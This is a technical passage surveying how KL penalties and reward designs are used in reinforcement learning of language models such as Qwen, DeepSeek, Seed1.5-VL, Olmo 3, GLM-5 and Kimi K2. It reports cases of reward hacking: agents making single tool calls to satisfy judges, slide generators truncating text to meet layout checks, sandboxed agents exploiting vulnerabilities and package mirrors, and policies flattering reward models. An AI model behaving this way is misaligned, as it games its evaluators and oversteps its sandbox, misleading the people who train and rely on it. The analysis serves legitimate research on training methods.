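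Forgetting could produce the same scores even with flawless rewards, and how much the model forgets depends on the data mix. The team does not list mathematics or programming among the abilities General RL targets, but it also does not say whether the prompts included math or programming problems. If they did not, adding some might have prevented the decline without changing the reward models.

Separate training runs could distinguish these explanations. One could replace the preference reward model with rules or reference answers on as many prompts as possible, and another could add maths problems while leaving the other rewards unchanged. A run with a larger β would be less informative because a KL penalty limits drift whatever its cause, so the cause would still be unknown if the decline disappeared.

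### Qwen2.5-Math: a combined reward with β = 0.001

An earlier Qwen recipe does have a published KL coefficient. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes math models trained with GRPO, using both a verifier and a reward model to score every response. All the reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty toward a reference model with β = 0.001. DeepSeek later used the same value for R1-Zero.

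The reward model produces a score $r_m$, which can be any number, and the verifier produces $r_v$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The combined reward is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1).$$

The function σ maps the learned score to the range from 0 to 1. Correct responses therefore receive a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. A wrong response cannot receive a higher reward than a correct one, however high the reward model scores it.

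The learned score can still change how strongly training reinforces each response. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong responses, and the reward model scores one of each pair 2 and the other −2. The combined rewards are 0.73 and 0.27 for the correct responses, and −0.27 and −0.73 for the wrong ones. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.33, 0.49, −0.49 and −1.33. With the verifier alone, they would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the wrong response with the high learned score about half as much as it would with the verifier alone, but never rewards it above a correct one.

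The reward model has more influence as the policy improves, because only its score affects the update when every response in a group is correct. Yang and colleagues chose problems that their fine-tuned models solved in two to five of eight attempts, and sampled 32 responses per problem during training. At first, almost every group contains both right and wrong answers. Once the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, about 19% of its groups are entirely correct, rising to 72% when it solves the problem 99% of the time.

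A β of 0.001 does little to limit the reward model's influence over the choice between correct solutions. If two of them have learned scores of 1 and 2, their combined rewards differ by 0.11. By the exponential formula, the optimal policy would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{109}$. Even if a real GRPO run ends far from that optimum, the reward formula limits the learned score's influence much more than a penalty this weak does.

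This reward model specialised in mathematics, unlike the general chat reward model that the Tülu 3 team tried adding to a maths verifier. Yang and colleagues trained it on six responses to each of 618,000 maths problems. They labelled each response by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the model to score correct responses higher. Its errors should therefore have less to do with chat style, although a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning still counted as correct.

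This reward model could pick out good solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 on MATH with one attempt, 87.1 with the most common answer from eight attempts, and 88.5 with the answer from those eight that the reward model scored highest. But choosing the best of eight produces a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 from the original policy. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further and produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

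Qwen2.5-Math shows that the Qwen team had used a small KL penalty in a hybrid pipeline before Qwen3. Yang and colleagues report no run with another β, so they do not show that the penalty was necessary. Their recipe also covers only mathematics, where a verifier could check every response, so it is weak evidence of what the team did when a preference reward model scored open-ended answers.

### Later Qwen reports

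Two months after the Qwen3 report, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. The Qwen team applied this algorithm to its latest Qwen3 models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues omit the KL term from their formulas "for brevity", so they may still have trained with one. They give no KL coefficient for their experiments, in which the rewards come from a verifier.

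GSPO limits drift from the sampling policy. GRPO uses the ratio of new to old probability for each token, which Zheng and colleagues found noisy enough to cause irreversible collapse in large models. GSPO instead clips the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response. Zheng and colleagues set its upper limit at 1.0004, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. The limit applies to the average per token, so a 10,000-token response could still become about 55 times more likely before clipping took effect. In their comparison, GSPO trained stably and more efficiently than GRPO.

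The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers models that work with images as well as text. Their reinforcement learning also has a reasoning stage with verifiable rewards, followed by a general stage with rules and judges. The judges compare each response with a reference answer, and the team no longer lists a preference reward model that scores responses without a reference. The report gives no KL setting for either stage, and its account of post-training again mentions KL divergence only under distillation.

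For these models, the team used another algorithm, which *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces as a replacement for abrupt clipping. The algorithm gradually reduces a token's weight in the update as its probability ratio moves away from 1, whereas clipping ignores the token once the ratio leaves a band. With a temperature setting of 1, a token whose probability has tripled keeps 42% of its weight. Like clipping, this limits only drift from the sampling policy. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the objective without a KL penalty toward a reference model, but that does not show whether the Qwen team added one in its own training runs.

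The 2026 Qwen3.5 models have no reported KL setting yet either. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still listed in its references their technical report as forthcoming.

### Reward hacking in Qwen3-VL

The Qwen3-VL team does report one clear case of reward hacking. It trained models to examine images over several turns with tools, such as one for zooming in. One judge model scored whether the final answer was correct, and another scored whether the model had interpreted the tools' output properly and reasoned coherently. In early experiments, the models learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required, because that was enough to earn both rewards.

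The team responded by adding a third reward, which compares the number of tool calls with a target for each task. Another model had estimated these targets in advance from each task's difficulty. The new reward removes the advantage of always stopping after one call, but a model could reach the target by making pointless calls.

A stronger KL penalty might not have helped. The team first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples, mostly simple questions that it could answer after one tool call. If the hacking appeared in models trained on those examples, making a single call was already normal behaviour under the likely reference policy. A KL penalty would then have discouraged the longer investigations that the team wanted.

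## Penalties set by type of task: DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed1.5-VL

The recipes described so far use one KL coefficient for a whole training stage or do not report one. A developer can also set the coefficient by type of prompt, because the training code measures a divergence for each response and can weight each one differently. In the invented example with a rare exploit, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 let the exploit take over under the reward model but improved the policy under the verifier. Separate coefficients might have helped there, with 0.5 for advice and 0.1 for mathematics.

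DeepSeek reported in 2025 that different domains benefit from different KL penalty strengths. ByteDance published two KL coefficients for a single training run.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed stage

For R1, DeepSeek trained on reasoning first and added preference rewards at the end. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek instead began by training specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing, and general questions. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training examples for the final model. Fine-tuning on those examples brought the final model's performance close to that of the specialists, and one more stage of reinforcement learning eliminated the remaining difference.

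That last stage uses GRPO on reasoning, agent and alignment prompts together. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward combines a rule-based outcome check, a length penalty and a bonus for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a generative judge grades each response with a rubric specific to the prompt.

Agentic search uses both kinds of reward. DeepSeek generated questions with confirmed answers, then added prompts from its helpfulness data for which a search tool was useful. The judge scores responses to the added prompts. A KL coefficient set by domain would therefore not correspond exactly to the kind of reward.

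DeepSeek merged the stages because training in sequence often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. In a mixed stage, maths problems keep appearing alongside requests for advice, so a change that makes the model worse at maths soon lowers its maths reward. Mixing the tasks therefore partly substitutes for a KL penalty, though only for abilities that the prompts exercise and the rewards measure.

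Merging the stages also exposed the policy to learned rewards for longer. R1's preference phase lasted only 400 steps, to limit reward hacking, but V3.2's final stage ran for thousands of steps, apparently with some prompts scored by a learned reward model throughout. DeepSeek does not explain what made the longer exposure possible. The rubrics may be harder to exploit than R1's preference reward model, the verifiable prompts may have kept the policy from drifting, or the KL penalty may have helped.

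### A weak penalty for mathematics

DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain. In some domains, such as mathematics, a relatively weak penalty or none could improve performance. DeepSeek published no coefficients with this finding, and its training objective contains a single β. The finding may come from the mixed stage or from training the specialist models, each of which could have had its own coefficient.

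DeepSeek also does not say that judged tasks received the strongest penalty. That is a reasonable inference, because mathematics has unusually reliable checks, but there are other explanations. Mathematics may need more room for long reasoning, as *DAPO* argues. Agent tasks may need a stronger penalty to keep training stable, even though rules score most of them.

Some mathematics training uses a learned reward instead of a programmatic check. DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data, but added the reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a language model grades written proofs. If DeepSeek also used a weak KL penalty for these proof tasks, it combined that penalty with a learned reward.

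V3.2 also changes the effect of a given β. Its version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation, the step that turns near-ties into full-size advantages. Judge scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 now produce advantages of 0.0075 and −0.0025, while one correct answer and three wrong ones produce 0.75 and −0.25. Near-ties between judged responses therefore have little effect on the policy. At β = 0.001, the penalty for one unit of divergence equals 10% of the gap between the judge's scores but only 0.1% of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. So even with a single coefficient, V3.2 restrains the policy more on judged prompts when the judge's scores are close.

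### How the K3 estimator goes wrong

DeepSeek also corrected the way GRPO estimates the KL divergence. The usual formula, called K3, comes from a 2020 blog post by the researcher John Schulman. For a token that the model has sampled,

$$K_3 = r - 1 - \ln r, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If the samples come from the policy, $r$ averages exactly 1. The $r - 1$ therefore averages zero, and the remaining $-\ln r$ averages the KL divergence. The extra $r - 1$ keeps the estimate from going below zero and usually makes it less noisy. As a measurement, K3 works well.

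Training, however, uses the gradient of the estimate, and a formula with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Differentiating K3 gives $(1 - r)\,\nabla \log \pi$, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. An update that reduces the penalty therefore pushes the token's log-probability up with weight $r - 1$. For the true KL divergence, the weight would be $\ln r$. These are the two weights for a token with a probability of 10% under the reference:

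| Probability under the policy | r | Push from K3 | Push from the true KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | −0.89 | −2.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | +1 | +0.69 |
| 1% | 10 | +9 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | +999 | +6.9 |

The weights are similar while the policy stays near the reference. When the policy's probability for a token falls close to zero and far below the reference's, K3 pushes it back up with a very large weight. The policy rarely samples such a token (about once in 10,000 draws if its probability is 0.01%), so most updates contain no such push and a few contain a very large one. DeepSeek found that these noisy updates accumulate, make the model's samples worse and destabilize training.

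Averaging over more samples would reduce the noise but not the bias. If the model has only two tokens to choose from, K3 pulls the policy back toward the token it gives 0.01% probability about 140 times as hard, on average, as the true KL would. This happens because GRPO's penalty gradient follows the KL with the policy and reference swapped, which heavily penalizes the policy when it stops producing something the reference produces.

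### The correction, with one token

DeepSeek multiplies K3 by an importance weight, $w = \pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy. Since $w$ depends on the policy too, the product rule adds a second term to the gradient:

$$\nabla (w K_3) = w\,(r - 1 - \ln r)\,\nabla \log \pi + w\,(1 - r)\,\nabla \log \pi = -w \ln r\; \nabla \log \pi.$$

The terms in $r$ cancel and only the logarithm remains. The weight $w$ also adjusts for sampling from an older version of the model. It is still needed when the policy has not changed and $w$ equals 1, because the trainer differentiates through it.

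Suppose a token has a probability of 10% under the reference, 0.02% under the sampling policy and 0.01% under the current policy. Then $r$ = 1,000, $\ln r$ = 6.91 and $w$ = 0.5. Plain K3 equals 992.1 and pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 999. The corrected estimate equals 496 but pushes it up with a weight of only 0.5 × 6.91, or about 3.5.

At β = 0.001, the uncorrected penalty's push is about 1 and the corrected penalty's is 0.0035. If the token appears in a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time, V3.2's advantage is 0.5, and the importance weight reduces its effect on this token to 0.25. The uncorrected penalty would then have four times the reward's effect, even though the coefficient looks negligible, while the corrected penalty would have about 1% of the reward's effect.

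The correction also strengthens the penalty where it is most useful with a learned reward. Suppose one token opens an exploit, and training has raised its probability from 0.1% under the reference to 50%. Plain K3 pushes that probability down with a weight of 0.998, and the weight stays below 1 however common the exploit becomes. The true KL gives a weight of 6.2. Averaged over samples from a two-token choice, the corrected penalty pushes the exploit's probability down about 3.5 times as strongly at the same β. DeepSeek presents the correction as a way to stabilize training and does not discuss this effect, which follows from the formulas. The same β therefore gives a different penalty strength before and after the correction.

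### Comparing estimators in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of K3 and K1 (the log-ratio of policy to reference), with each placed either in the reward or in the loss. The placement matters because changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for a given response and which responses the model writes. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, and a penalty in the reward captures only the second.

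For K1, the first effect averages to zero. K1 therefore has the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it only adds noise and applies no penalty on average. K3 needs both effects, so its gradient is biased in either place.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with β between 0.05 and 1 and an exact answer check as the reward. The samples always came from the current policy. K1 in the loss was unstable at several settings, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all of them. K3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, trained stably but gave worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, switching from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative improvements of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions, and gave Llama 16% and 4%.

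They also tried putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient for both K1 and K3. Both versions performed better than K3 in the loss alone. This supports the view that the bias is the problem, since K3 did better once its gradient was correct.

The comparison did not include DeepSeek's correction, which fixes only part of the bias. The correction gives the right gradient for the divergence at each token, treating the text before that token as given. But an early token also affects how far the rest of the response will drift. If a response opens with "What a brilliant question", the opening may be only slightly unusual and the flattery that follows much more so. The divergence of the whole response includes both, so its gradient should discourage the opening because of the flattery it leads to.

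Yao and colleagues add this missing part to GRPO. They compute the advantages from the verifier's rewards as usual, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 maths problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. These are averages over their six benchmarks:

| Model | No penalty | K3 in the loss | Penalty that includes later tokens |
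|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The largest model's results show how a poor estimate can make the penalty look harmful. A developer who compared only the first two columns would have dropped the penalty, but with the third version, the penalty raised the average by 8 points. The 4B model is a counterexample, since the usual penalty helped it most. The measure may also favour penalties in general, because it counts success in any of 16 attempts and so rewards variety, which a penalty can help preserve.

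Putting the penalty in the reward worked best for Shah and colleagues, but all three of Yao and colleagues' models collapsed when they tried it. Standardization probably explains the difference. Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by their penalties, and standardization turns those differences into full-size advantages however small β is. Shah and colleagues used a method that subtracts an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

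A better estimator does not justify a KL penalty in every setting. In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, lower values of β gave better results even with the correct gradient. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty beat all four versions of the penalty at β = 0.1. DeepSeek also reports its finding about mathematics directly after describing the corrected estimator. A bad estimator may therefore explain some of the harm developers have attributed to KL penalties, but training on mathematics with a reliable check still seems to need little or no penalty when the samples are fresh.

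Shah and colleagues got a different result with stale samples. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from versions of the model up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it at a β of only 0.005. All of these experiments used verifiable rewards, so they do not show whether a better KL estimate would also reduce reward model hacking.

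### Seed1.5-VL: two coefficients in one run

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with images, video and text, is the most direct example of a penalty that depends on the kind of reward. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (May 2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.00001 for general prompts, which a reward model scores, and 0 for verifiable prompts. ByteDance mixes both kinds of prompt in each batch. It applies the small penalty to general prompts to reduce the risk of reward hacking, and omits it on verifiable prompts to give the model more freedom to explore.

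These are the usual arguments about RLHF and RLVR, applied to individual prompts. The verifiable prompts include science and maths questions with images, visual puzzles, tasks that involve locating objects in a picture, and instructions that a pattern-matching program can check. For maths and science, the verifier converts the model's answer into a symbolic expression and compares it with the known answer. ByteDance removed problems that the fine-tuned model never solved in 16 attempts or solved more than 75% of the time.

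The reward model for general prompts is a vision-language model that compares two responses and predicts which is better. ByteDance trained it on each pair in both orders to counter position bias. During reinforcement learning, it compares the policy's response with a reference answer, which is either a known correct answer or the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. The reward is its predicted probability that the policy's response is better. As in R1, the reward model receives only the final solution, not the reasoning.

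Both kinds of reward lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty's strength is easy to judge. If the penalty counts the divergence of the whole response, each unit of divergence lowers the reward by 0.001% of the largest possible reward gap. ByteDance applies the penalty to only some prompts. By this measure, the penalty on those prompts is 500 times weaker than that of Tülu 3's 8B model, and probably 50 times weaker than R1's on a maths prompt with half the responses correct.

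A penalty this weak cannot offset the reward from a short exploit. Suppose an exploit raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.9 and has probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference, which would therefore never write it. A policy that always used the exploit would gain 0.3 in reward and lose 0.001 to the penalty. The penalty would have more effect on drift spread over a long response. Even so, a 10,000-token response would lose 0.1 only if its tokens were, on average, about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. That would be a severe change in the model's language, so the penalty might restrain a policy that was degenerating into nonsense, but not one that had learned to flatter.

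The penalty could still affect training in ways that the optimum does not capture. In the visual-spatial experiments, a β of 0.0001 prevented collapse, although by the same reasoning it should have done almost nothing. But ByteDance explains its choice of the two coefficients without reporting a comparison run, such as one with both set to zero. Seed1.5-VL therefore shows that a major developer considered learned rewards risky enough to treat differently, but it does not show that the difference in coefficients prevented any hacking.

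Other parts of the recipe probably did more than the KL penalty to prevent exploits of the reward model. The reward model's score is capped at 1, which rules out extreme rewards, and comparing each response with a good reference answer makes some exploits harder. ByteDance also trained with a variant of PPO and sampled only one response for each general prompt, compared with four or eight for each verifiable one. GRPO standardizes scores within a group of responses, which can turn small differences in the learned score into full-size advantages. With a single response, there is no group to standardize, so this doesn't happen.

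ByteDance also used the KL divergence as a diagnostic. Early in training, it reduced the share of general prompts on which reward and divergence both rose quickly, which it took as a sign that the prompts were too easy. The same pattern would appear if the policy quickly found an exploit, so the filter may also have removed some of the prompts most open to reward hacking.

The policy can learn undesirable behaviour from the reward model on general prompts and carry it over to maths answers. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because its coefficient is zero on maths prompts and very small on general ones.

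### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek abandoned the mixed stage in its next major version. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still trains specialists with GRPO, but combines them through on-policy distillation. The final model writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. The objective is a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten teachers:

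$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is a teacher and $w_i$ its weight. As in Qwen3's distillation, there is no reward. DeepSeek says that this method avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning.

Training separate specialists makes it easy to set the KL penalty by domain, since each run can have its own β. Distillation then passes the effect of each β on to the final model. Maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from its optimal policy, so distilling a specialist that had reached its optimum would give the final model the specialist's objective, including its β. Real specialists stop short of the optimum, but distillation still trains the final model to reproduce any exploits they have learned.

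DeepSeek does not give the specialists' coefficients, saying only that GRPO's settings stay close to those in its earlier work. It mentions reference models when describing low-precision training, which suggests that at least some runs kept a KL penalty. For the distillation stage, it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled token, because the estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. This removes the need for K1 or K3 but requires handling more than 100,000 probabilities for every token.

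V4 also replaces scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with the policy itself, which grades responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek considers these scores highly robust. But if the policy drifts, its judging drifts too, and a flaw shared by its answers and its judging could be harder to detect than one in a separate reward model.

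*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, now with over 40 teachers. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms and reports no new KL setting. Nearly all of its reinforcement learning now uses partly stale samples, the condition in which Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped. DeepSeek describes two remedies, limiting how stale the samples can be and masking the oldest tokens.

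The reward hacking that DeepSeek reports came from agents working in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and others obtained answers through services that mirror software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what the agents could access and by counting a crashed environment as a failed attempt.

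## Recipes that mix both rewards without a KL penalty

DeepSeek and ByteDance weakened the penalty for some prompts, but other developers have trained on learned rewards with no penalty toward a reference policy. Ai2's Olmo 3 is the clearest case, because one stage combines verifiers with a judge and, according to Ai2, has no KL term. Zhipu AI dropped the penalty in GLM-5's reasoning stage, where judge models supplied some of the rewards. Moonshot AI limited Kimi K2's drift from the sampling policy rather than from a reference policy.

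### Olmo 3: a judge in the mix and β = 0

Olmo 3 succeeds Tülu 3 and keeps its order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Think models, which reason at length, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage used only verifiers. Olmo 3 adds general chat prompts and uses Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, to score the responses from 0 to 1.

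| Prompts | Source of the reward | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Program | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| Mathematics | Program | 30,186 | 64,000 |
| Programming | Test cases | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| General chat | Judge | 21,387 | 49,950 |

The judge scores 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts. It compares the response with a reference answer if there is one. Two of the three chat sources come with reference answers, so the judge probably works without one only on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. WildChat prompts make up 7% of the Think prompts and 11% of the Instruct prompts.

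All the prompts share one objective, so β = 0 applies to the judged prompts too. Ai2 calls removing the KL term common practice and cites *DAPO* as one precedent. It says that removing the term allows less restricted updates and does not lead to over-optimization or unstable training.

Ai2 does not support this statement with a matched run that kept the penalty. It explains that reinforcement learning experiments were too expensive to test every choice, and that it tested algorithmic changes mainly on mathematics. If it tested the KL term that way, the result provides little evidence about judged prompts. The successful final run is still evidence that a hybrid pipeline can train stably at β = 0.

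Like DeepSeek-V3.2, Olmo 3 also does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. This reduces the judge's influence, because small differences between its scores have little effect on the policy.

### Signs of over-optimization in Olmo 3

Ai2 saw over-optimization when it trained on one domain at a time. In a run on instruction-following prompts alone, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell as IFEval scores rose. With the full mixture, IFEval scores rose about as much without the same drop in AlpacaEval. Ai2 attributes this to the judge, which kept rewarding well-formed chat responses. In this case, a learned reward protected the model from the side effects of a verifiable one, as a KL penalty might otherwise have done.

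The mixed run also earned lower training rewards in each domain than the single-domain runs, yet its benchmark scores were similar or better. Ai2 suggests that mixing may prevent some reward hacking. But the lower rewards could also reflect less training on each domain, since a mixed run is split among them.

The unpenalized stage helped the finished Instruct models in some areas and harmed them in others. The 32B model here is Olmo 3.1, the updated version.

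| Benchmark | 7B after DPO | 7B after RL | 32B after DPO | 32B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.5 | 44.3 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 43.3 | 40.9 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 20.7 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
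| Safety | 89.9 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The larger model lost almost 10 points on AlpacaEval in a stage that rewarded it for good chat responses. AlpacaEval uses a different judge from Qwen3-32B, the one used in training, so we would expect this drop if the policy had learned to produce qualities that Qwen3-32B in particular scores highly. The preference stage may have made the policy more likely to learn them, since many of its preferred responses came from the same model.

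Reward hacking is not the only possible explanation. Most of the prompts were unrelated to chat, and a model that has learned to satisfy formal constraints or solve hard problems may write less appealing answers. The fall on PopQA suggests a broader drift, since no reward in the mixture targeted recall of obscure facts. A KL penalty would have discouraged both kinds of drift, but it might also have reduced the very large gains in mathematics. In its PPO stage, which used a KL penalty, Tülu 3's 8B model gained a point on AlpacaEval but less than two points on MATH.

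To tell these explanations apart, Ai2 would need the training judge's scores on held-out chat prompts and human ratings of the same responses. If the judge's scores rose while the human ratings fell, the policy was exploiting the judge. If both fell, training on the other domains had probably reduced chat quality.

### GLM-5: explicit for reasoning, silent for general training

*GLM-5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. The reasoning stage uses GRPO with IcePop, a method for handling numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them. Zhipu removed the KL term from the original IcePop objective "to accelerate RL improvement", but reports no comparison of runs with and without it.

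The parameter β in the training settings, which has a value of 2, sets the range of mismatch that IcePop tolerates and is not a KL coefficient. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 30% in the training software and 25% in the generation software. The ratio is 1.2, within the permitted range of 0.5 to 2, so the token counts toward the update. If the generation software had given it 10%, the ratio would be 3 and the token would not count. Both probabilities come from the same version of the model, so IcePop doesn't measure anything the model has learned.

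This reasoning stage already mixes both kinds of reward. It covers mathematics, science, programming and reasoning with tools, and Zhipu assigned each domain and data source its own judge model or evaluation system. The rewards are binary, so an answer that exploits a judge model earns no more than a correct one. Zhipu reports stable gains in all four domains. These results support dropping the KL penalty when judges decide whether an answer is right, but not when rewards measure taste.

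The general stage uses learned rewards much more broadly. It aims at correct answers, empathetic and natural conversation, and quality in particular tasks such as writing, role-play and translation. Zhipu combines three sources of reward:

- Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express.
- Outcome reward models give consistent scores, but Zhipu considers them more open to reward hacking.
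- Generative judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

Combining a reward model with a judge can help when they have different weaknesses. If a confident opening raises the reward model's score by 0.3 but lowers the judge's by 0.4, it reduces the combined reward under equal weights, so training does not encourage it. If confidence raises both scores, combining them does not help. Zhipu also uses responses by human experts as examples of style, because optimizing on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

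Zhipu does not say whether it also removed the penalty in this stage. Its description of general training gives no objective, KL coefficient or reference policy. Zhipu calls the reasoning objective its "RL algorithm backbone" and reuses it for a later distillation stage, so the general stage may well have used it too. Zhipu dropped the penalty when training GLM-5 with judges of correctness, but it is unclear whether it did the same with preference-style rewards.

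Zhipu reports clear reward hacking in a different part of the work, where it trained a specialist model to generate presentation slides. The rewards there came largely from rules and measurements of the rendered page. The model learned to cut off overlong text and manipulate spacing, which met the geometric targets without making the page look better. Zhipu closed these loopholes in the renderer. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and human raters preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's.

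### Kimi K2: a policy that grades itself

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes one reinforcement learning process for tasks with and without verifiable answers. For maths, logic and programming, K2 learns from known answers and tests. Separate judge models check whether the context supports K2's factual claims and whether K2 resists attempts to elicit harmful content. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 grades its own responses.

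The model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, fluent conversation and an objective tone. A second set is meant to prevent known exploits, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the response is good. Human annotators add rubrics for particular kinds of prompt.

Moonshot trained the critic on preference data before reinforcement learning began and kept updating it during the run, using responses to verifiable prompts. If the critic ranks an elegant solution with a wrong answer too highly, checking it against the known answer reveals the mistake. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement on subjective tasks too. It should help most where reasoning errors matter, because maths answers can't teach the critic matters of taste, such as whether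 a poem is sentimental.

K2's objective has no fixed reference policy. For each response, training minimizes

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the prompt, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy and τ is a positive constant. The expression is zero when the policy has multiplied the response's probability by $e^{(r-\bar{r})/\tau}$. This is nearly the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with τ in place of β and the sampling policy in place of the reference. K2 therefore does have a KL-style restraint, but it restarts with every batch.

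As with DeepSeek-R1's moving reference, small changes can accumulate over rounds. Suppose τ is 10, an exploit earns 1 point more than an ordinary answer, and the exploit initially appears in one response in a thousand. If each round reaches its optimum, the exploit makes up 13% of responses after 50 rounds and 96% after 100. A larger τ would slow this growth but not limit it.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may train K2 to sound certain when it should not, because they prohibit disclaimers and hedging and favour a single decisive answer. The rule against hedging does remove one way of padding an answer. Because the critic and the policy are the same model, the critic may also fail to detect habits that the policy has acquired.

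Independent votes suggest that training without a KL penalty did not ruin K2's responses. On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes from people comparing anonymous responses. K2 can't have earned those votes just by scoring well with its own critic. But people may also like undue confidence, and the ranking doesn't show how K2 would have done with a KL penalty.

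### From Kimi K2 to K3

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds joint training on text and images, and a system in which one agent divides a task among others. The coordinating agent's reward combines the outcome of the task with bonuses for genuine parallel work and for subagents that finish. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero. The bonuses encourage the agent to try parallel work early on, and removing them takes away the incentive to start pointless subagents.

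DeepSeek-R1 used the opposite order for an exploitable reward, adding preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. Moonshot's schedule leaves time for training on the main reward to correct bad habits, but only those that make the agent less successful.

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces the largest model in the series, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and went through reinforcement learning in general, agentic and programming domains. According to third-party research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine experts, each for a combination of domain and reasoning effort, and then merged them by distillation. K2's single joint process is therefore a poor guide to how K3 handles learned rewards.

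### Nemotron-Cascade: preferences first

After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) runs RLHF with a reward model, then reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics and programming, in that order. Tülu 3 also trained on preferences before verifiable rewards, but it used DPO on stored responses for the preference stage. RLHF trains on fresh samples, so the policy can learn exploits that no stored response contains.

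NVIDIA argues that this cascade resists catastrophic forgetting, whereas DeepSeek merged its stages for V3.2 because training them in sequence had caused forgetting. If the RLHF stage teaches the model a bad habit, the later stages correct it only when it breaks a rule or produces wrong answers, so a habit of flattering the user could survive all three.

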